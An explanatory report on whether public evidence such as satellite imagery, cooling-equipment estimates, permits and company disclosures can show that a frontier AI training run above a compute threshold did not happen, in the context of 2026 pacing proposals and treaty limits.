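# Can open-source evidence show that a frontier AI training run did not take place?

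## What a training run is and why anyone needs to show that one did not happen

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves an existing one. The largest runs keep thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months, and few companies or states can afford one. During 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies proposed limits on how fast anyone should build stronger models, and the United States and China opened talks on the risks of AI. If such limits take effect, a company or government will at some point say that it kept to them and did not carry out some large run, and outsiders will want to know whether to believe it. This is a negative claim, meaning a claim that a specified event did not happen within a stated time, place and set of actors. Outsiders will often have only public information to test it with, and how much they can learn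 from that information depends on what a run physically consists of.

### How developers train a model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs text from an enormous collection through the model, measures how far off the predictions are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The average error is the model's loss, and perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described this process as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and argued that most other techniques in the field only harness the intelligence it produces.

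One chip could not finish a frontier training run in a human lifetime, so developers split the work among thousands of chips. Each chip handles part of the text or part of the model, and the chips exchange results over fast connections throughout the run.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning more than they used to. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organization Epoch AI, reports that the best score on its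 index of model capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincides with a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The timing is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the speedup. Even so, anyone who looked only for pretraining could miss a run that made an existing model much stronger, so "training run" here covers both stages.

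Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, without changing its weights. It can use the same chips in the same buildings as training. The two also overlap a little, because during reinforcement learning the model generates the attempts that the grader scores, which is the same kind of computation as answering a user. Inference can also be a source of capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that laws on frontier AI largely assume that progress comes from ever larger pretraining, while developers were turning to models that "reason" at length before they answer. If Caputo is right, correctly finding that nobody had carried out a large pretraining run would not show that no AI had become more capable.

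### Counting the computation

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the strongest models of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. It gives a limit on FLOP per run as an example of what an agreement might impose. Some published rules already contain limits of this kind.

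Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. In practice it does less, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilization is the share of the theoretical speed that a run achieves. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 800 years on one H100 or 29 days on 10,000 of them.

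Those ten thousand chips need a data center, a building or campus that supplies computers with electricity, cooling and network connections. IT power is the electricity that the computers themselves use, excluding cooling and other overhead. For ten thousand H100s and their servers, it is roughly 13 megawatts, about the average use of ten thousand American homes. The example is two years behind the frontier, and newer chips do more work per watt, but in a run of any size the number of FLOP determines how many chips are needed for how many days, and those chips need power. Conversely, Wasil and colleagues point out that a good measurement of the energy reaching a data center would allow an estimate of the FLOP performed inside, though a rough estimate might catch only large violations.

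### What counts as open-source evidence

Open-source evidence is information that anyone can lawfully obtain, whether free or bought, such as satellite images, building permits, company filings and job postings. The term comes from intelligence work and is unrelated to open-source software. In one case that Wasil and colleagues cite, the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

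A state can draw on more evidence than the public can. Wasil and colleagues list methods that a government can use without the suspected country's consent, including satellite images, electricity-grid data obtained through espionage, and the reports of suspicious payments that banks file with the authorities. The public can buy satellite images but cannot get the other two. An insider's account is available to the public if it appears in a newspaper, but not if it reaches only an intelligence agency.

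Inspectors can count chips, interview staff and read training records, but only if the country or company under suspicion consents. Even then, Wasil and colleagues think that a visit to a data center would probably reveal a forbidden run only if the chips kept some log of their own activity. An observer can therefore learn little about the computation from seeing the outside of the building, or even from walking around its server halls.

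Company logs come closest to a direct answer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026), Dean and Larsen proposed that each AI company keep a database of all the computation it uses. The database would record the chip-hours for every job and details such as the type of work, so that research can be distinguished from inference for customers. In their illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's computation without pacing and 20% with it. They do not trust the basic version of the scheme to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to get around it, but they argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

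Nobody outside the companies has such logs. On 17 September 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which acknowledged that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs and published three measurements as a start. One of them is how Anthropic allocates its computation. That figure is now public, but outsiders have only the company's word for it until someone else checks it. Anthropic said it planned to let outside evaluators do so.

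Those evaluators may not be able to publish all the evidence they see. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to the company so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up research there. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe where redactions affected them, but the public could not check those conclusions against most of that evidence. METR also reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even with the better evidence that access provided, it still had to draw inferences from an incomplete picture.

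### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, tools they said the world lacks today (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Their employers moved in the same direction within weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki called for the whole industry to slow down in early September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told staff that the company, after an earlier pause in development, was open to slowing alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). On 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

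Endorsing a slower pace leaves open what exactly a company must refrain from, and each proposal since then would need a different check.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out three steps that September. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei called the embedded evaluators the key to making any commitment verifiable, and listed checking compliance abroad among the challenges of the last step. He also wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. A company following the plan would therefore keep training, and others would need to verify that it did not train past some limit. That is harder to judge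 from outside than whether its machines stood idle.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Such a speed limit concerns both how a company does its research and how much computing it does, and public evidence is mainly about the amount of computing.

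Pachocki's proposal of 22 November is closer to a plain prohibition. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. On 2 December, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considered the simplest form, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity than today's for at least the next few months. Verifying compliance would mean showing that no company bound by the rule had carried out such a run. Larsen and colleagues thought the proposal good but inferior to others, partly because developers could game the measure. Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, while noting that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A more basic difficulty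 for outside observers is that they cannot determine a model's loss from buildings or power bills. With only public evidence, they have to ask instead whether a run large enough to cross the limit took place, and the answer will be inaccurate if a better method reaches the same loss with less computation.

The companies have not agreed on what to limit, either. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman explaining to employees three proposals that the industry is discussing, and stresses how hard it will be to get every frontier developer to agree on one. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Donald Trump among the obstacles.

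The talks between the United States and China have produced less to verify. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, and neither limits training. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the two presidents were still far apart on rules in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement concerns the use of finished models,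 so a search for training runs could not test it.

If the two countries ever agreed to limit training, each would have to confirm that the other had not carried out a forbidden run, possibly without inspectors on the other's territory. Wasil and colleagues argue that international agreements require verification, and that states might be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably check. Public evidence would be particularly useful because anybody can re-examine a satellite image or a company filing, whereas a government that relies on secret intelligence may be unable to show its evidence to allies or its own citizens.

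### One find against many empty searches

Showing that a training run happened takes less evidence than showing that one did not. To show that a company trained a large model last spring, one sound piece of evidence is enough, such as a technical report in which the company describes the run and its size, even if the searcher left many other places unchecked. A new data center full of chips is not enough, because it shows only that somebody could have trained a model there. Its owner may have spent the spring using the chips to answer customers' questions with existing models.

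The strength of a negative claim depends heavily on how thorough the search was. Suppose two analysts each report finding no sign of a run, but one spent an afternoon reading the news and the other spent a year going through satellite images, power records and chip sales for the whole country. Only the second has given much reason to think that the run did not happen.

The difference between them is detection probability, the chance that a given search would have found the run if it had happened. If a search would catch eighty out of a hundred runs of the size in question, in the sort of places where this developer might carry them out, its detection probability is 80%. This probability depends on both the search and the run, so a search that would almost certainly detect a run on a hundred thousand chips may have little chance of detecting one on five thousand. It does not directly measure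 how likely the run was in the first place. Finding nothing should lower suspicion considerably if the search had an 80% chance of success, but hardly at all if it had almost no chance.

In the other twenty cases the search would have produced a false negative, a finding that no run took place when one did. The analyst sees the same empty result whether or not the finding is correct, and may not learn of a mistake until the developer releases the model months later, if ever. The analyst therefore has to estimate the chance of a miss from what the search covered and what it left out.

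## Turning "no training run" into a claim that can be checked

An analyst can estimate the chance of missing a training run only after defining which run to search for. The claim "this company ran nothing above 10^27 FLOP from March to June" is specific enough to guide a search. For it to be false, about 120,000 H100e must have worked on one run for the whole four months, or a larger number for a shorter time. The claim "nobody anywhere trained a frontier model" is too vague to test. "Frontier" might mean above a certain amount of computation or close to the best model of the day, "nobody" includes states and companies the analyst has never heard of, and without dates a run in any year would refute the claim. A testable claim must specify the actor, the amount of computation, the period, the places and the activities that count.

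### Actor, period and place

A company's denial of a training run should cover any training that anyone performed for it, whoever owns the machines, because AI companies do much of their work on chips they don't own. Amazon owns the largest known AI data center by IT power, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Epoch AI lists it under the names of both Amazon and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from several cloud companies, and according to Epoch AI the arrangement for any given data center is often secret. A denial that covers only the company's own buildings could therefore be true and still give outsiders very little information.

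States face the same problem with location. "No such run took place on our territory" is easier to check than "none of our companies carried out such a run", but it doesn't cover runs on chips that those companies rent abroad.

A longer period makes a denial harder to check, since a developer with more time needs fewer chips. The claim also needs a rule for runs that start before the period or end after it. Suppose a developer spreads a run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP evenly over February to July. Only about 0.8 × 10^27 of it falls between March and June, so the developer could say that it used less than 10^27 FLOP on any run in those months. Counting the whole of any run that was under way during the period prevents this.

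### Which activities count

Published rules differ on which computation counts toward a training run's total. A 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared two of them. President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, counted pretraining and post-training, which is everything done to the model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. The European Union's AI Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. The difference can be substantial. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget.

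Distillation is harder to classify. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student can perform nearly as well with far less computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. Policies typically count only the student's run. Adding the teacher's whole training to every student's total could put almost any small model over the threshold. A workable rule is to count the student's training plus the computation that generated the teacher's outputs, and to treat the teacher as a separate run with its own dates.

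In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem when deciding which uses of computation a slowdown should restrict. They would rather count some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI progress, and they disregard activities that use little computation. They also want a definition that still works when companies relabel what they do. A claim that no training run took place also benefits from a broad definition, because outsiders can rarely distinguish one kind of training from another. But the definition must exclude inference for customers, because otherwise no company with a popular product could truthfully make the claim.

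Abandoned runs should be counted by the computation performed before they stopped. A developer who plans a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP and stops at 60% has performed 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and has a partly trained model, even if it never leads to a product.

Developers also return to old models and train them further. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training on the forum LessWrong, thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pretraining in this way. Four stints of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on the same weights add up to 1.2 × 10^27, though no single stint exceeds 10^27. The safest definition of a run is therefore all the computation that goes into one set of weights, at however many sites.

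With these choices made, the company's denial might read: "Between 1 March and 30 June 2026, neither we nor anyone working for us, at any location, carried out or continued a training run totaling more than 10^27 FLOP, counting pretraining, reinforcement learning, the generation of training data and abandoned work."

Real commitments are less specific. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in Chinese. That specifies the actor, the activity and a minimum delay, but "next frontier model" doesn't specify an amount of computation. A company could keep such a promise while pretraining smaller models and continuing reinforcement learning. To check it, outsiders would first have to guess how large the postponed run would have been.

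### From FLOP to chips, power and days

Once the claim contains a number of FLOP and a period, one formula gives the chips that a violation would have required:

H100e needed = FLOP / (1.979 × 10^15 × utilization × seconds)

The constant is the number of 8-bit operations an H100 can perform per second, which Epoch AI uses to define one H100e. It is about twice the earlier figure of 10^15, which applies to 16-bit operations. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit figure because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers. A developer training in 16 bits on H100s would need about twice as many chips.

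At 40% utilization, one H100e performs about 6.8 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 1.46 million H100e-days, such as 14,600 H100e for 100 days or 4,000 for a year.

The power a training run needs depends on the number and type of chips it uses. Colossus 2, the data center of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI in Memphis, has 946 megawatts of IT power and about 1.11 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. The figure for New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, is 1.27 kilowatts. Less efficient chips, such as Huawei's, need more, and 2.1 kilowatts is a reasonable upper allowance for them. At 0.85 to 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, the 100-day run needs about 12 to 31 megawatts.

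| Size of run (FLOP) | H100e for 100 days | IT power for 100 days | H100e for a year | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1,460 | 1.2 to 3.1 MW | 400 | 3 hours |
| 10^26 | 14,600 | 12 to 31 MW | 4,000 | 32 hours |
| 10^27 | 146,000 | 124 to 307 MW | 40,000 | 13 days |
| 10^28 | 1.46 million | 1.2 to 3.1 GW | 400,000 | 131 days |

The last column assumes that the owner gives every chip to one job and that utilization holds at 40%. Neither is likely, since chips lose more time to communication as their number grows. But even a tenth of Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days. An analyst therefore cannot show that a company of this size lacked the capacity for such a run, and would instead need to know what its machines were doing in a particular two-week period. For a run of 10^28 FLOP, no single data center that Epoch AI has found could finish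 in 100 days, so an analyst might be able to rule out such a run from capacity alone.

Slow runs cause the opposite difficulty because they can use small facilities. Four thousand H100e need only 3 to 8 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that facilities become much harder to detect below roughly 10,000 H100e. A claim that no run above 10^26 FLOP took place in a whole year therefore covers runs that a good search might easily miss.

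Utilization is the least certain number in the formula. For 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need 29,200 H100e at 20% utilization, 19,500 at 30%, 11,700 at 50% and 9,700 at 60%. Reinforcement learning tends toward the low end, because a model generates its attempts one word fragment at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. An analyst testing a negative claim should still assume a high rate, because assuming 30% and finding no facility with 19,500 H100e does not rule out a facility with 9,700 running at 60%.

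The capacity of a known site is uncertain too. Epoch AI often infers the number of chips from the site's IT power, which it may infer from the cooling equipment. It expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site whose estimated capacity falls just short of what a run needed therefore remains a candidate.

### Thresholds in laws and treaty proposals

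People who claim that no training run took place will usually use the threshold in a law or agreement, if there is one. The largest of these thresholds is 100,000 times the smallest.

The frontier AI laws of California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) both set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act sets one of 10^25. A developer who exceeds the threshold takes on safety duties, but the laws do not forbid large runs. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently.

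Proposed treaties go further and prohibit runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling or verifying AI development and found thresholds in four. Three of these, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The fourth and strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt progress toward superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP.

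| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Above the threshold | H100e for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety duties | 14,600 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Safety duties | 1,460 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | Prohibition | 146,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^25 | License | 1,460 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Prohibition | 1,460 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Prohibition | 146 |
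| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 1 to 2 |

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they consider setting the limit too high far worse than setting it too low. Their ban would have covered some capable models of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. To make the ban enforceable, they would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e outside a monitored facility. At 40% utilization, sixteen H100e would need about two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP. An outsider using public evidence is very unlikely to find a cluster that small, and satellite images would fall far short of showing that a country had complied. The proposal relies instead on inspectors, chip tracking and intelligence agencies.

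*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit processing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second respectively. By Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, these limits equal about 5,000 and 50,000 H100e running at full theoretical speed. A speed limit is easier for outside observers to check than a limit on total compute, because buildings and power equipment give some indication of how fast a facility can compute but much less of how long it spent on one job. A speed limit can also be stricter. At 10^19 operations a second, a developer would need more than three years to reach *A Narrow Path*'s limit of 10^27 FLOP.

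### Why the threshold keeps moving

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. These include some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote the same day that public estimates had generally been too high and that some models had used considerably less than 10^26. The compute figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from McCandlish.

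Nesov's revision of an earlier estimate shows how far off careful outsiders can be. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained the early Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on the equivalent of some 50,000 H100s, but halved the number of chips after the disclosure. Anyone who had used the old estimate to decide what a forbidden run would look like would have searched for a facility twice too large. Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and suspects that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

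Kaplan attributed the low numbers to better algorithms, which in recent years have improved capability more than additional computation has. According to 机器之心, he also thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP and without otherwise restraining its research. That developer would still need a lot of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

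*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 35 million H100e-hours, which would cost $70 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, or less than 1% of the quarter's spending. If that were Anthropic's largest run, a true statement about it would leave out nearly all of the company's computing that quarter.

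Researchers have tried to measure how fast algorithms reduce the need for computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that, for models built to the same recipe, capability rises with the logarithm of training computation:

C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training FLOP, k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Better recipes would have delivered roughly half of the frontier's annual gain with computation held fixed.

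The sixfold figure is rough. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50, mainly because they estimated k from three families of four models each. Llama 3.1 alone implies a factor of 20, which they distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. They also had too little data to test whether algorithms improve faster at large scales than at small ones. When they considered the models with the best recipes, whatever their overall capability, the central estimate rose to nine.

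MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 per year for 2023 to 2025, using the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation. Older work covering 2012 to 2023 found a factor of about 3. MIRI's measure may be more relevant to a claim that no training run took place, because the suspected actor will often be trying to match what others have already built. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, left distilled models out of their data, and distillation is one of the least compute-intensive ways to catch up.

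Suppose training a model with a certain capability took 10^26 FLOP in December 2026, or 14,600 H100e running for 100 days. A year later, a 100-day run would need about 4,900 H100e if efficiency had improved threefold, 2,400 if sixfold, and between 240 and 910 on MIRI's figures. These rates all come from past data, and progress may have sped up since. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, though Radar Digital notes that measures of capability did not accelerate equally.

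An analyst checking a claim that no training run took place has to consider only the methods that existed at the time. To judge whether a company could have trained a certain kind of model in spring 2026, the analyst should assume the training efficiency of that period, with an allowance for methods the company had not published. A treaty limit, by contrast, has to hold for years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that its compute threshold must fall over time to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities, while better chips make it possible to perform the same number of FLOP in a smaller facility.

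If "frontier" means close to the strongest model of the day, the threshold may rise instead. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's postponed pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer can therefore truthfully say it has trained no frontier model while training a model that would have been the world's strongest a year earlier. Whoever writes the claim has to decide which meaning of "frontier" matters.

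### Whether computation can stand in for capability

Most people who want to know whether a run took place are concerned about what the resulting model might do. It is still practical to word claims in FLOP, because outsiders have some chance of observing the chips.

Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind list further advantages in their essay. Developers decide roughly how much computation to use before training starts, auditors can check it afterward, and the unit is the same for every organization. The writers also expected frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that use the most computation. On this view, a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, not predict exactly how capable each one is.

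Reinforcement learning weakens the connection between computation and capability. The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more computation. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, although some of the gain came from letting o1 reason longer before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise a pretrained model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, with about a fifth of the computation used for pretraining.

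Kaplan's data also suggest this. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. However, these comparisons concern loss, and the later models may also have used more computation in total, so the comparisons are only weak evidence against a claim that counts all training.

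A count of training computation doesn't cover what happens after a model's release. Giving a finished model a web browser or a programming environment can make it much more capable without changing its weights.

Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would let developers share algorithmic advances openly because monitors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. On LessWrong, backslashN concluded pessimistically from Anthropic's disclosure that if frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may already be. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the truly dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match its successors. Both inputs are guesses, but a capability claim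 needs this kind of reasoning, which starts with a specific model and estimates the least computation that could reproduce it.

A finding that no run exceeded some threshold therefore supports a finding about capability only if the capability could not have been reached below that threshold. The analyst has to argue for this separately and state the efficiency assumed. A threshold well below the best estimate of the compute needed leaves a margin for error but enlarges the search. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would cover many additional capable models, but the analyst would then have to rule out a site with 1,460 H100e and one to three megawatts of IT power.

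## Looking for unknown data centers with satellite images, permits and power records

The chips for a large training run need a building with power and cooling, and anyone can buy satellite images of such buildings. The hard part is knowing where to look. When a company denies having trained a model "at any location", an analyst has to check the publicly known data centers and also consider whether an unlisted one could have held the chips. For a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, the analyst would be looking for one or more sites with a total of about 146,000 H100e and at least 124 megawatts of IT power.

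### From a rumor to a building

Most searches start with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public database of 96 AI data centers lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media as sources of leads. A search for one site often turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch's analysts also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

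Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that planned American data centers, unlike planned power plants, are not listed in a downloadable public queue. Developers often conceal their involvement behind obscure holding companies for as long as they can, and Meta used one called Wildcat LLC.

A lead may identify only the county where a data center is located. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of the area and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They matched the buildings there to a known Amazon data center in Indiana. For initial searches like this, they use Google Earth and the European satellite Sentinel-2, whose images are free and frequent but have a resolution of only ten meters. At that resolution, a building of 2,000 square meters covers about 20 pixels,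 which is enough to notice construction but not to tell a data center from a warehouse.

Telling a data center from a warehouse takes images with a resolution of about 50 centimeters or better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts look for three things on or around a large, flat-roofed building. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators are rows of similar boxes without fans. A substation, which receives power from the grid, is usually a gray slab crowded with metal frames and cables. If the building has only trucks and loading bays around it, it is probably a warehouse. These signs aren't always visible, because Chinese substations often have a roof over them and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors.

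### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment gives an estimate of their power. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the capacity of each unit, and one formula does the rest:

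IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

The overhead is slightly more than 1 because the equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists the flow of cooling water through the towers, which converts to about 212 megawatts. If the overhead is a factor of 1 to 1.2, which is reasonable for Google, the building has an IT power of 175 to 210 megawatts.

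Estimating the number of chips from a building's power is less certain. Unless the owner has disclosed the type of chip, the analysts infer it from estimates of what the company bought a quarter earlier. If a building like the one in Omaha contained only AI chips and used as much power per H100e as Colossus 2 or New Carlisle, it could hold between 138,000 and 248,000 H100e, depending on which site it matched. The low figure is slightly too few to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days, and the high figure is more than enough.

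The power estimate can also be wrong. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, but in practice the estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of a reference value. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, which may be slightly optimistic because the analysts tuned the model partly on the same reference data. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a negative claim, so anyone who wants to rule out a site with an estimated 100 megawatts should check whether 140 would have been enough, although some estimates will be off by more than that.

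Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When the analysts applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The mistake was easy to notice because the number was unrealistic for a building of that size. An underestimate that made a large site look ordinary might have gone unnoticed.

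Independent sources help catch such errors. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, based on sources including substations, cooling equipment, gas turbines and direct reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147.

### Dating the start of operation

A building completed in July cannot have hosted a run in May, so the date a site began operating can rule it out. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows one campus in Inner Mongolia from cleared land in October 2023 to the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 GPUs and 170 megawatts of power in August 2026.

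The analysts worked out when each building started running mainly from its fans. A satellite camera records different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a fan leaves colored smudges in the picture only if it is spinning. Smudges appeared over Building 1 on 11 June 2025. In March 2026, water vapor above the same building suggested that it was still running. Building 4 had its cooling towers by then but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By 12 May, the fans on Building 4 were turning and cars were parked in front.

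A training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization would have taken 77 days using Building 1 alone, or 18 days using everything running on the campus in August 2026.

These are the latest possible start dates, because a building may have been running for some time before anyone photographed it. A February 2025 image shows Building 1 structurally complete, 107 days before the 11 June image with the smudges. If its chips started running right after the February image, they could have performed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP by 11 June. An analyst who took 11 June as the first day of operation could therefore miss an entire run above the threshold in California's law.

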